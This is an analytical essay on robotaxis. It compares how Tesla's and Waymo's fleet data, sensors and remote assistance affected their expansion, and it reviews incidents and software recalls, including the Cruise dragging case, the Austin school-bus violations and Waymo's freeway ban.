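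Whichever is right, little seems to have changed when Tesla's FSD total reached 10 billion miles. Tesla had already taken employees out of some Austin cars when the total was between 7 and 8 billion, and customers still had to supervise the software after it passed 10 billion. In October 2026 the company was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

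### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elluswamy argues that cameras are enough because people drive with their eyes. On this view, camera images contain the information a car needs, and the hard part is extracting it. Developers added other sensors in the days of the DARPA races because software then wasn't intelligent enough to drive without them.

Cameras are also cheap, as BASENOR's *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy* points out, which helps explain how Tesla got so much data. A company can put cameras in millions of cars that people buy for other reasons, whereas expensive lidar would have made those cars harder to sell. The decision to rely on cameras partly explains both Tesla's large pool of data and its limited sensors.

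The case for more sensors is that they fail in different ways. Low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar, and lidar can measure the distance to an object that the camera software doesn't recognise. People can drive using vision, but that doesn't show that a computer small enough to fit in a car can do so equally well, and robotaxi companies want to crash much less often than people do. Even Tesla's labelling software used radar to help label camera images in 2021, so a sensor can be useful in training even if the finished software drives without it.

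Tesla's service has shown that cars with only cameras can carry paying passengers without a driver, at least in areas the company has chosen. But it is much too early to say that cameras alone are safe enough. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles to show that a car is no deadlier than a human driver, and the service's 2 million miles are less than 1 percent of that.

Elluswamy's own account also suggests that this choice delayed Tesla. If early software was too weak to rely on cameras, a company that relied on them had to wait for the software to improve, while others could start sooner with lidar and detailed maps.

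### Why the largest fleet was not first

One explanation is that extra miles add little once a fleet has covered the common situations. If so, companies with very different mileages should be ready at about the same time. Waymo, Cruise and Apollo Go were all running driverless services by 2022 with fleets far smaller than Tesla's, so a company doesn't need billions of miles to begin. The experiments in which gains flattened as routine data accumulated also support this explanation.

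This explains why Tesla had no lead, but not why it was more than five years behind Waymo. Even if its extra miles were useless, Tesla should have been level with the others, so something else must have held it back.

The most likely causes of Tesla's lag are its sensors, the computers in its cars and its late move to learned planning. If so, its software should have improved sharply when the company changed one of them, even without a similar increase in data. Some evidence suggests that it did. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported figures collected by Tesla drivers showing that the distance the software drove on highways between critical interventions had risen from 85 miles to 724 within about six months, after a change from version 12.5 to version 13.2. Tesla's total FSD mileage grew about fourfold in all of 2024, so a more than eightfold improvement in half that time probably owed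 a lot to better models or more computing. However, the figures come from volunteers and may reflect easier routes or different judgements about which interventions were critical.

Tesla's older cars provide a cleaner comparison. The company can train the software for all its cars on the same pool of data, but cars with the older AI3 computer can't run the full version 14. Tesla had to make a smaller version, "v14 lite", that imitates the full one and works with the older cars' computers and cameras. Lambert reports that the company then skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading those cars. More data can't make up for a computer that can't run the software trained on it. This doesn't prove that Tesla's newest cars have the same problem.

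The timing also fits the switch to learned planning. Tesla had collected data from customers for more than eight years when version 12 replaced most of its hand-written driving code in early 2024, and it removed the first employees from its taxis about two years later. But Waymo's 2020 service grew out of a planner that still combined learning with explicit reasoning, so a fully learned planner can't have been essential. It probably mattered more to Tesla, which had no lidar or detailed maps to make planning easier. Tesla also added training computers over the same period, and it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

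The obstacle Elluswamy calls the hardest is that a car may drive perfectly for a year and then have one failure that stops the whole programme. Tesla therefore needs to test its software on rare cases, and it has trained a second neural network as a simulator. Given recent video and the car's steering and acceleration, this network generates the next moments of video from all eight cameras. Engineers use it in closed-loop tests to check whether a new version of the driving software would avoid an old mistake, such as passing too close to a person walking a dog.

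In that example, the simulator left out a stop sign from the original scene. Elluswamy said the sign didn't matter for the test, which is reasonable, but the same omission could ruin a test of how the car behaves at intersections. Baidu is taking a similar approach with its Apollo Go service. In November 2026 it launched an AI model that simulates roads, and it is using the model to train the service's cars for other countries, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Better simulators would reduce the advantage of Tesla's larger fleet.

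### Whether Tesla's data will pay off later

Tesla's data may still prove decisive. A policy trained on driving from many places might need more time to become good enough for its first city but much less for the next fifty. In that case, Tesla should expand faster than Waymo did at the same stage, prepare less for each city, and eventually make its customers' cars driverless.

The early signs are mixed. Tesla went from one metropolitan area with driverless rides to six between January and July 2026, whereas Waymo took about two years to go from Phoenix to San Francisco. In a second talk, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said that FSD could drive in China when Tesla first released it there, although Tesla had trained it on no Chinese data. This suggests that the software applied what it had learned elsewhere well. But those cars had human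 supervisors, and a system can handle most unfamiliar roads without being reliable enough to drive on them alone.

Tesla's driverless mileage is growing fast. It averaged about 100,000 miles a week between late July and early September and about 250,000 a week for the rest of September. Musk has said that robotaxi mileage is growing by more than 10 percent a week. At 10 percent, Tesla would need about six months to reach Waymo's recent pace of 3 million miles a week. But Waymo is growing too, and plans to have nearly five times as many cars by the end of 2027. Doubling is also much easier for a small fleet like Tesla's than for a large one.

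Tesla's driverless fleet could overtake Waymo's more suddenly if it included customers' cars. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026. If it made 1 percent of those cars driverless, it would have about 17,000, roughly four times Waymo's fleet. Older computers would rule out many subscribers' cars, and Tesla would have to accept much more of the risk when driverless ones crashed.

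If Tesla overtakes Waymo, its data may not be the reason. Tesla builds its own cars and has the installed capacity to make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. It also started later, with better chips and learning methods, and could draw on other companies' experience. State rules differ too, and Tesla was still using safety drivers in California after it had removed them from cars in Texas and Florida. The companies may also accept different levels of risk before they remove the safety driver.

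It would be easier to separate the effect of data from that of sensors if a company had lidar on millions of customers' cars. Until one does, the best test is to compare Tesla's rate of serious failures in its first weeks in a new city with its rate in Austin, and then make the same comparison for Waymo. If training on a large pool of data has enabled Tesla's software to drive almost anywhere, its failure rate should rise less than Waymo's in a new city.

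## New cities and new vehicles: what carried over and what was redone

If what a fleet learns in one city carries over to others, each new city should take less time than the last. Waymo's launches did speed up. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Stripe co-founder Collison in a March 2026 interview that the company took about eight years to go from its first driverless operations to carrying outside passengers in four cities. Shortly before the interview, it had opened four more in one day.

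### The dates, city by city

The first test drive in a city is a poor starting point for measuring how long Waymo took to launch there. Google's cars were driving around the Bay Area by 2010 and in Austin by 2015, and Waymo had driven in 25 US cities by the end of 2018, long before it offered rides in most of them. Later milestones are easier to compare. In its newest cities, Waymo first offers driverless rides to its own employees, then gradually admits members of the public, and finally lets anyone with the app order a ride.

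| Area | First driverless trips | First driverless rides for the public | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | about 2017 | by October 2020 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 2022 | June 2024 |
| Dallas | by February 2026 | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| San Diego | after 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Tampa | after 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
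| Las Vegas | after 8 July 2026 | 15 September 2026 | not yet on 21 October 2026 |

The Phoenix date of 2017 follows from Dolgov's figure of eight years. The July dates come from *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026), and the September dates come from *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) and *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). Among the cities missing from the table, the service in Los Angeles opened to everyone in November 2024, Austin and Atlanta had a service by August 2025, and Miami had one by March 2026.

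Waymo took about two years to go from its first driverless trips in San Francisco to a service open to everyone there, but at most 14 weeks in San Diego and Tampa. Such a large difference would be hard to explain if Waymo's engineers had to teach the software each city from scratch.

Permits and business choices also affect the dates. Waymo got final approval for San Diego only in late August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). But Tampa and Denver, which didn't need California's permission, opened on the same day as San Diego, so the permit probably didn't add much to the wait. Waymo received permission for Sacramento at the same time as for San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*) but had not opened there by October.

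The newer services also started small. In October 2026, the Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles, compared with about 350 in Phoenix. Waymo (2026) says it admitted nearly 150,000 people from its interest list in Dallas before opening the service to everyone. It had only about 100 cars there in September, so it may have kept the list because it was short of cars rather than because the software wasn't ready.

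By 2026 Waymo also had more money and more practice at running a taxi service and dealing with officials. The dates alone can't separate the effects of these advantages from those of shared learning. The best evidence for shared learning is that Waymo opened in several cities at once, which would have required several times as many engineers if each city had needed its own software.

### What carries over and what needs local work

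Dolgov thinks of expansion mainly in terms of operating domains rather than cities. Waymo builds and tests its software for a domain described by conditions such as freeways, fog, snow and traffic density, then checks whether a particular city falls within it. On this view, Dallas is easy if the cars can already handle the conditions there.

The 2020 service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, used the fourth generation of Waymo's system in Pacifica minivans. Dolgov describes Chandler as medium to low in complexity. For the fifth generation, Waymo collected data across the United States and chose to deploy in the hardest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix. It also replaced many small learned models with a design that had AI as its backbone. Dolgov calls this the big discontinuous jump and says it made the later parallel launches possible.

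Waymo therefore changed its data, software and sensors at about the same time. The jump supports the argument that large learned models make better use of pooled data, but it is weak evidence of how the extra data would have affected the old software. San Francisco was also a good choice for a company planning to expand, because a car that can handle the city's hills, fog and crowds has less to learn in most other American cities.

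A new city still needs its own preparation. When Waymo announced its plans for Germany, it said it would start by mapping city streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Some of the mapping is now easier to automate because Waymo has a model whose outputs include detailed maps, but a car still has to drive down the streets to collect the sensor data.

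Road signs differ between countries, so Waymo connects vision-language models to its own models to help interpret them. Dolgov reports strong results on tasks where the system has seen few or no local examples. A model that can already recognize British road signs, for example, shouldn't need a fleet to collect thousands of examples of them.

Local customs are harder to look up. Dolgov compares driving to a conversation in body language, in which each driver's movements affect what the others do next. Edging forward at a junction may seem polite in one city and aggressive in another. The software can learn some of these customs from recordings of local traffic, and the tests with specialist drivers can reveal what it has missed.

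Waymo's cars use microphones to detect sirens and work out their direction, often before the emergency vehicle is visible. Sirens and uniforms vary between countries, so detectors developed in Phoenix may not work as well in Tokyo. The company also needs staff who can talk to the local police after a collision.

Dolgov said Waymo could not put its San Francisco software straight into a car in London. It would first have to collect data, specialise the software somewhat and, finally, validate the result. He sees no gap in the core technology. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its record in American cities reasonably supports it, at least for places without much snow.

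### Freeways, snow and driving on the left

Rare events are worse on freeways, which look easy because little happens on them most of the time. Dolgov mentions grills falling onto the road and cars spinning out of control. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles an hour carries about 3.4 times as much energy as it does at 35.

Waymo treats freeways as a separate stage even in cities where it already carries passengers. On the day it opened Dallas to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. It described those tests as the final step before offering freeway rides to the public. Its cars had driven on freeways in other cities before the company pulled them back in May 2026. Waymo could use that experience in its software for Dallas, but it still wanted to test the software on the city's own freeways.

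Snow is a harder case for fleet learning, because a million miles in Phoenix include no icy roads. When asked what carries over least well, Dolgov names cold winter weather. Part of the problem is hardware. Sensors need heating and cleaning, because ice on a lens blinds the camera however well the software drives. The software must also control a car whose tyres are slipping, which Dolgov says takes a lot of work beyond what a general vision-language model provides.

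Waymo designed its sixth-generation system partly for winter weather. Waymo (2024) said it had used lessons from winter road trips to protect each sensor, and could change components such as the cleaning equipment for colder climates. Waymo (2026) said new radar software improved performance in rain and snow. The public service in Denver opened in September 2026, so it has not yet been through a full winter.

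Human visitors find driving on the left difficult because they have to suppress habits, but Dolgov says it is "actually not that hard for computers". Much of what the software has to predict, such as how quickly a cyclist can turn or how long a bus takes to pull out, is the same on either side of the road.

Service in London and Tokyo should eventually test this claim. In March 2026 Waymo planned to begin operating in both cities by the end of the year, and it scheduled commercial service in London for September. Popa reports that it had not received a permit by 15 September, so the delay is weak evidence of how well the software handles London. In Toronto, where Waymo aims to carry its first riders in 2028, it will have to handle both a new country's rules and heavy snow.

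### What happens to old data when the car changes

A company that changes its sensors risks losing some of the value of its old recordings. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The fifth generation had more than twice as many cameras, though the new ones have a resolution of 17 megapixels. They are mounted in different positions and produce different images, so a network trained only on the old images may recognise objects less reliably in the new ones.

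The old recordings still show what happened on the road. If a cyclist swerved round an opening car door in 2022, the cyclist's path and the right response to it are the same whichever camera recorded the swerve. Old data should therefore remain more useful for prediction and planning than for perception. Waymo's use of explicit objects and road layouts helps keep it useful for those tasks.

Waymo said in 2024 that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its models, but did not say by how much. By then it had tested the new sensors over thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation, and it expected to remove the human driver in "about half the time".

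The dates suggest a smaller saving. Waymo (2020) introduced the fifth generation in March 2020, and driverless rides in San Francisco began in 2022, 22 to 33 months later. The sixth generation took 18 months, from August 2024 to February 2026. But a company can announce a new generation early or late in its development, and the fifth generation had to operate in a much harder domain than the fourth.

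The sixth generation is still the better test of how much work a hardware change takes, because Dolgov says its software is "pretty much the same" as the fifth generation's. Even with most of the learning already done, Waymo took a year and a half to go from introducing the sensors to driving without a human. Engineers had to test individual parts, the assembled system and the complete car, and more old recordings would have shortened only some of that work.

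The first car to use the new system was the Ojai, a van that Waymo designed around passengers rather than a driver. The public began riding in it in May 2026 (Waymo, *Welcoming riders in the Ojai*, 2026). By 19 August, all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use it (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026).

Waymo is putting the same system into the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which it was still testing with a specialist on board in mid-2026. A different body puts the sensors at different heights and changes how the car brakes and turns. Most of what the driving policy has learned about other road users can carry over, but engineers have to check that the new car responds correctly to the policy's commands.

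### Cars, depots and cleaning

A company can copy its software to more cars only once it has them. In February 2026, Waymo's factory near Phoenix, which fits the driving system to vehicles, was beginning to scale up towards a capacity of tens of thousands a year. The fleet then had just over 3,000 vehicles. Eight months later it had 4,000 to 4,500, a growth rate of roughly 1,500 to 2,300 a year. Some new cars presumably replaced old ones, but the fleet was growing far more slowly than the planned capacity would allow.

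Cost also held back growth. Waymo says its sixth-generation sensors are much cheaper, partly because ordinary carmakers now buy lidar and radar in large numbers. Dolgov says the hardware's cost is comparable to that of an advanced driver-assistance system. If so, Waymo can expand partly because other companies' supply chains improved, which its own driving data did nothing to speed up.

In February 2026, Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 trips and drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 19 trips and 190 miles a day for each car. An electric car driving that far needs to charge about once a day. It also needs somewhere to park, and someone to clean it when a passenger leaves a mess. Waymo uses a model that runs outside the car to check the interior after a ride, and if the model finds a mess, the car goes to a depot.

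Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) lists the people this requires: mechanics, electricians who build and maintain chargers, construction workers who build the depots, cleaners, security staff, managers, and professional drivers who help validate the software. Waymo says it brings hundreds of job opportunities to the cities it serves, but gives no figures by city or type of work.

A company has to repeat this work in every city, and the amount grows with the fleet. It can learn to run depots more efficiently, and a cheaper car or faster charger helps everywhere, but a depot in Phoenix can't charge cars in Denver. These limits matter much more now that the same software can drive in 15 metropolitan areas than they did in 2015, when Google had only a few dozen test cars and no software good enough for a public service.

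### How often the cars ask for help

Robotaxis also rely on remote assistance. Cruise has disclosed more than any other company about how often its cars needed it. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban areas. According to Gizmodo, the company later added that a session typically occurred every four to five miles. Its cars often started these sessions proactively.

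Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The New York Times, as quoted in Nexa (2023), a mailing list, reported 1.5 workers per vehicle across the whole operation, with interventions every 2.5 to five miles. The two staffing figures are compatible because the larger one covers all operations staff, and it takes several employees to keep one post filled day and night.

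Waymo has disclosed its remote staffing but not how often its cars need help. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its agents were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that all seven companies he asked refused to say how often their vehicles needed help. Waymo called the number a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

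Waymo's ratio of one agent for every 43 cars may overstate its improvement on Cruise, because it includes cars that are parked or charging. The fleet drove a combined 24,000 miles or so in an average hour. If the moving cars averaged 25 miles an hour, about 950 would be on the road at once, or 14 for each agent. If Cruise counted only cars on the road, the two companies had similar staffing ratios.

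Staffing limits how often agents can help. Each agent covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. Cruise's figures imply that a session lasted between 20 and 50 seconds, assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour. If a Waymo session takes 30 seconds, agents working without a break could handle at most one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives, or one every 11 miles if it takes two minutes. The true rate must be lower, because agents have to be free when a request arrives, but Waymo's numbers don't rule out the belief Brooks reported, that its cars get guidance every few miles.

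Frequent requests would not mean that people were secretly driving the cars. Waymo says an agent's answer arrives within seconds, which is far too slow to prevent most collisions, and that the car keeps driving in the meantime. Some requests only ask whether the car is clean or occupied. Waymo (2021) pointed out that the cars can also drive without a phone signal, as in San Francisco's Broadway Tunnel. At 25 miles an hour, about 14 taxi drivers would be needed to cover the miles that one agent supports, so most of the work of driving has moved to the software.

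Waymo and Tesla give their remote staff different powers. Waymo's agents can suggest a path, which the car can reject. A few specially trained agents can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though as of February 2026 Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's remote operators can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

Advice can still affect safety. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The car could have rejected the advice. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that remote helpers will not disappear soon and that the car and its helper should be judged on whether they are safe together. This standard is sensible because passengers rely on both.

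Remote assistance probably brought robotaxis to the public sooner. A company can launch before its software can handle every blocked street if the car can stop safely and request help from a person. People then handle some of the rare situations while the software learns to handle more of them.

Staffing for remote help seems manageable in ordinary conditions. At Waymo's February ratio, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, and fewer if the request rate keeps falling. It is harder when many cars need help at once, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or take some robotaxis out of service.

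## Incident reports: rare events and errors shared by every car

Local preparation and remote staff do not prevent every failure, and companies must make part of the record of failures public. When a manufacturer in the United States finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it must file a recall notice with NHTSA. A robotaxi company usually owns its cars and can update their software itself, so a recall seldom sends a car to a garage. The company has often finished the repair before it files the notice.

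The notices are useful for dating the first known events and the correction, but they contain less about causes. In four that Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026, the cause field is empty or marked as not reported, though the description of the defect sometimes gives the cause.

### A towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup that was angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

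Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) gives the cause as a wrong prediction of where the pickup would go. Vehicles normally travel in the direction they point, but the pickup and the truck pulling it kept pointing in different directions. Waymo called the situation rare. When it filed the recall two months later, it had driven just over 10 million driverless miles.

Waymo began installing a tested correction on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. The recall covered about 444 vehicles, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*. None of the later Waymo recalls described below concerns a towed vehicle, so the correction may well have worked, although the cars rarely meet a situation that would test it.

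If one human driver in a thousand would misjudge that pickup, the chance that two in a row would do so is about one in a million. But two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so the chance that both hit the pickup is close to the chance that one does. In principle the first car's experience could help every other Waymo, but the second car arrived only a few minutes later, too soon to benefit.

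### The Cruise collision

Two months earlier, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a woman and thrown her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi detected her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The car then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She was severely injured.

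Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic. A human driver who had just run someone over would probably have stayed put or got out to look. Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes like this, so the car's error is a clear case of missing data. But a bigger fleet would have been a poor remedy, since a company can't wait for more people to be trapped under its cars. Engineers could have staged the event in simulation, or added a rule that the car must not move after a crash until it has accounted for everyone it detected nearby.

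Cruise then mishandled its reports to the authorities. Early on, it told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging when they held meetings on 3 October, but they did not point out the dragging. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

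Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent therefore deserves some caution. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened their own investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A software update might have corrected the manoeuvre within weeks, but it could not have restored regulators' trust. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM halted the service and then disbanded it, so there is no driverless record from which to judge whether a corrected version would have worked.

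### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and to stay stopped while its signals are active. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to an update. Waymo's software had long included features that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and moved the car forward to clear the way. The older features had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method was presumably better in other situations.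 The combination produced a fault in all 3,067 cars that the recall covered.

The repair went as follows:

1. By mid-September, the release was on most of the fleet.
2. On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. The company later identified this as the first known case.
3. In October, engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause.
4. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule.
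5. Between 5 and 17 November, after validation, Waymo installed it on every affected car.

Waymo took eight weeks to get from the first known case to the last updated car. It spent just over five of those weeks noticing the problem, finding the cause and writing the correction, and less than one on the final step before installation began. More cars would have produced the first cases sooner, but engineers would still have had to work out why the cars were moving.

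The Austin school district, rather than Waymo, found some of the cases. After an incident in Atlanta, the district reviewed video from its buses' stop-arm cameras and discovered violations that the bus drivers had not reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The earliest was in the first week of school in August, before most cars had the new release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, while the district alone had issued 20 by early December, so some violations probably had other causes.

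The violations continued after the correction. The district had documented 19 by the time it wrote to NHTSA, and Government Technology quotes its letter as stating that five came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo told the district on 17 November that the problem was fixed, so a delayed update can't explain the 20th violation, on 1 December. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

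The district counted 14 violations in roughly the first eleven weeks of the school year and five in the six weeks from 1 December, which included the winter holiday. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that the November update solved much of Austin's problem.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It did agree to work with the district on collecting data, The Washington Times (2025) reports. A photograph in Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) shows Waymo testing its software on the district's buses in December. Such tests provide examples faster than waiting for a fleet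 to encounter them, since the engineers can presumably choose where the bus stands and how its lights are set.

In one of the January violations, mentioned earlier, a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes what happened. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers went past in another lane. The Waymo sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth driver passed, an agent in Michigan answered no. The Waymo drove on, and the car behind it followed.

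That failure looked like the recalled one but had a different cause, so completely fixing the recalled fault could leave this one in place. In the recalled fault, the software wrongly gave way to a bus it was already stopping for. In January, the software stopped correctly but could not interpret the signals with confidence, and it received bad advice.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. The weekly rate may still have dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while the period afterwards could cover most of a year. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according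 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, the problem took about six months to bring under control, rather than eight weeks.

### Gates, floods and closed freeways

Waymo took even longer to reduce its cars' collisions with gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA began asking about it in May 2024. The release that Waymo credits with making such collisions much less likely did not reach the whole fleet until 26 December 2024.

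Some of these collisions resulted from how the software detected the barrier and others from how it responded. A chain across a driveway is thin enough to miss easily, and a gate may be an obstacle only when it is shut. Recordings of more barriers would have helped with both problems, but Waymo had known of examples for two years, so finding them was not the main difficulty.

A company can react much faster by restricting where and when its cars drive than by improving their software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water on a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads where they might meet deep water. The restriction covered all 3,791 affected cars, which included both fifth- and sixth-generation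 systems. Two weeks later, the company was still developing the permanent remedy.

Closed freeway lanes have been harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what led Waymo to withdraw from freeways in May. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

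According to the notice, this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise more construction zones, give them more weight, and slow the car when it might be in one.

The correction did not last. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions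 and corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports. Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person is directing traffic. It was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

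Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", and nobody was hurt. But every car runs the same software, so when one car mishandles roadworks, the next to arrive is likely to do the same. That is why five cars made the same kind of mistake in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another.

### When many cars stop at once

A driving fault shared by every car shows up only when a car meets the situation that triggers it. A whole fleet can also fail at once if its cars depend on the same staff or network.

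One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The surge in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, had the cars park and brought them back to depots in waves.

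The same checks had worked in smaller outages, but this one produced more requests. Suppose a company's agents can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, a car waits a few seconds. If 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach an agent. A precaution that causes almost no delay on an ordinary day can therefore block streets during an outage, even though no car is driving badly.

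Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Within days of the outage, it was rolling out an update that told each car about power cuts in its area, so that the car could cross dark intersections with less help. Only another large outage can show how well this works. Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. This is reasonable because an earthquake could also cut the phone connection that the cars use to ask for help.

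Baidu's Apollo Go had such a failure on the evening of 31 March 2026, when between 80 and 100 of its robotaxis stopped on ring roads and other main roads in Wuhan. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes this to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. Some drivers ran into the backs of stopped cars, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

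Stopping is often safest for a single car that cannot handle a situation, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars do it on fast roads. More driving data would not have helped, because the cars stopped for a reason unrelated to the traffic around them. A draft national standard completed in June would require Chinese systems to handle a lost connection on their own.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. It resumed in three districts at the start of August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes these as suburban areas with simpler traffic. By early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause or its corrections. China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months, which affected other companies, as San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation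 des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

### How quickly a correction reaches the fleet

The table gives the time from the first known event to a correction on every affected Waymo car.

| Fault | First known event | Correction on every car | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | nearly 25 months | collisions much less likely, according to Waymo |
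| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 days | no later recall for the same fault |
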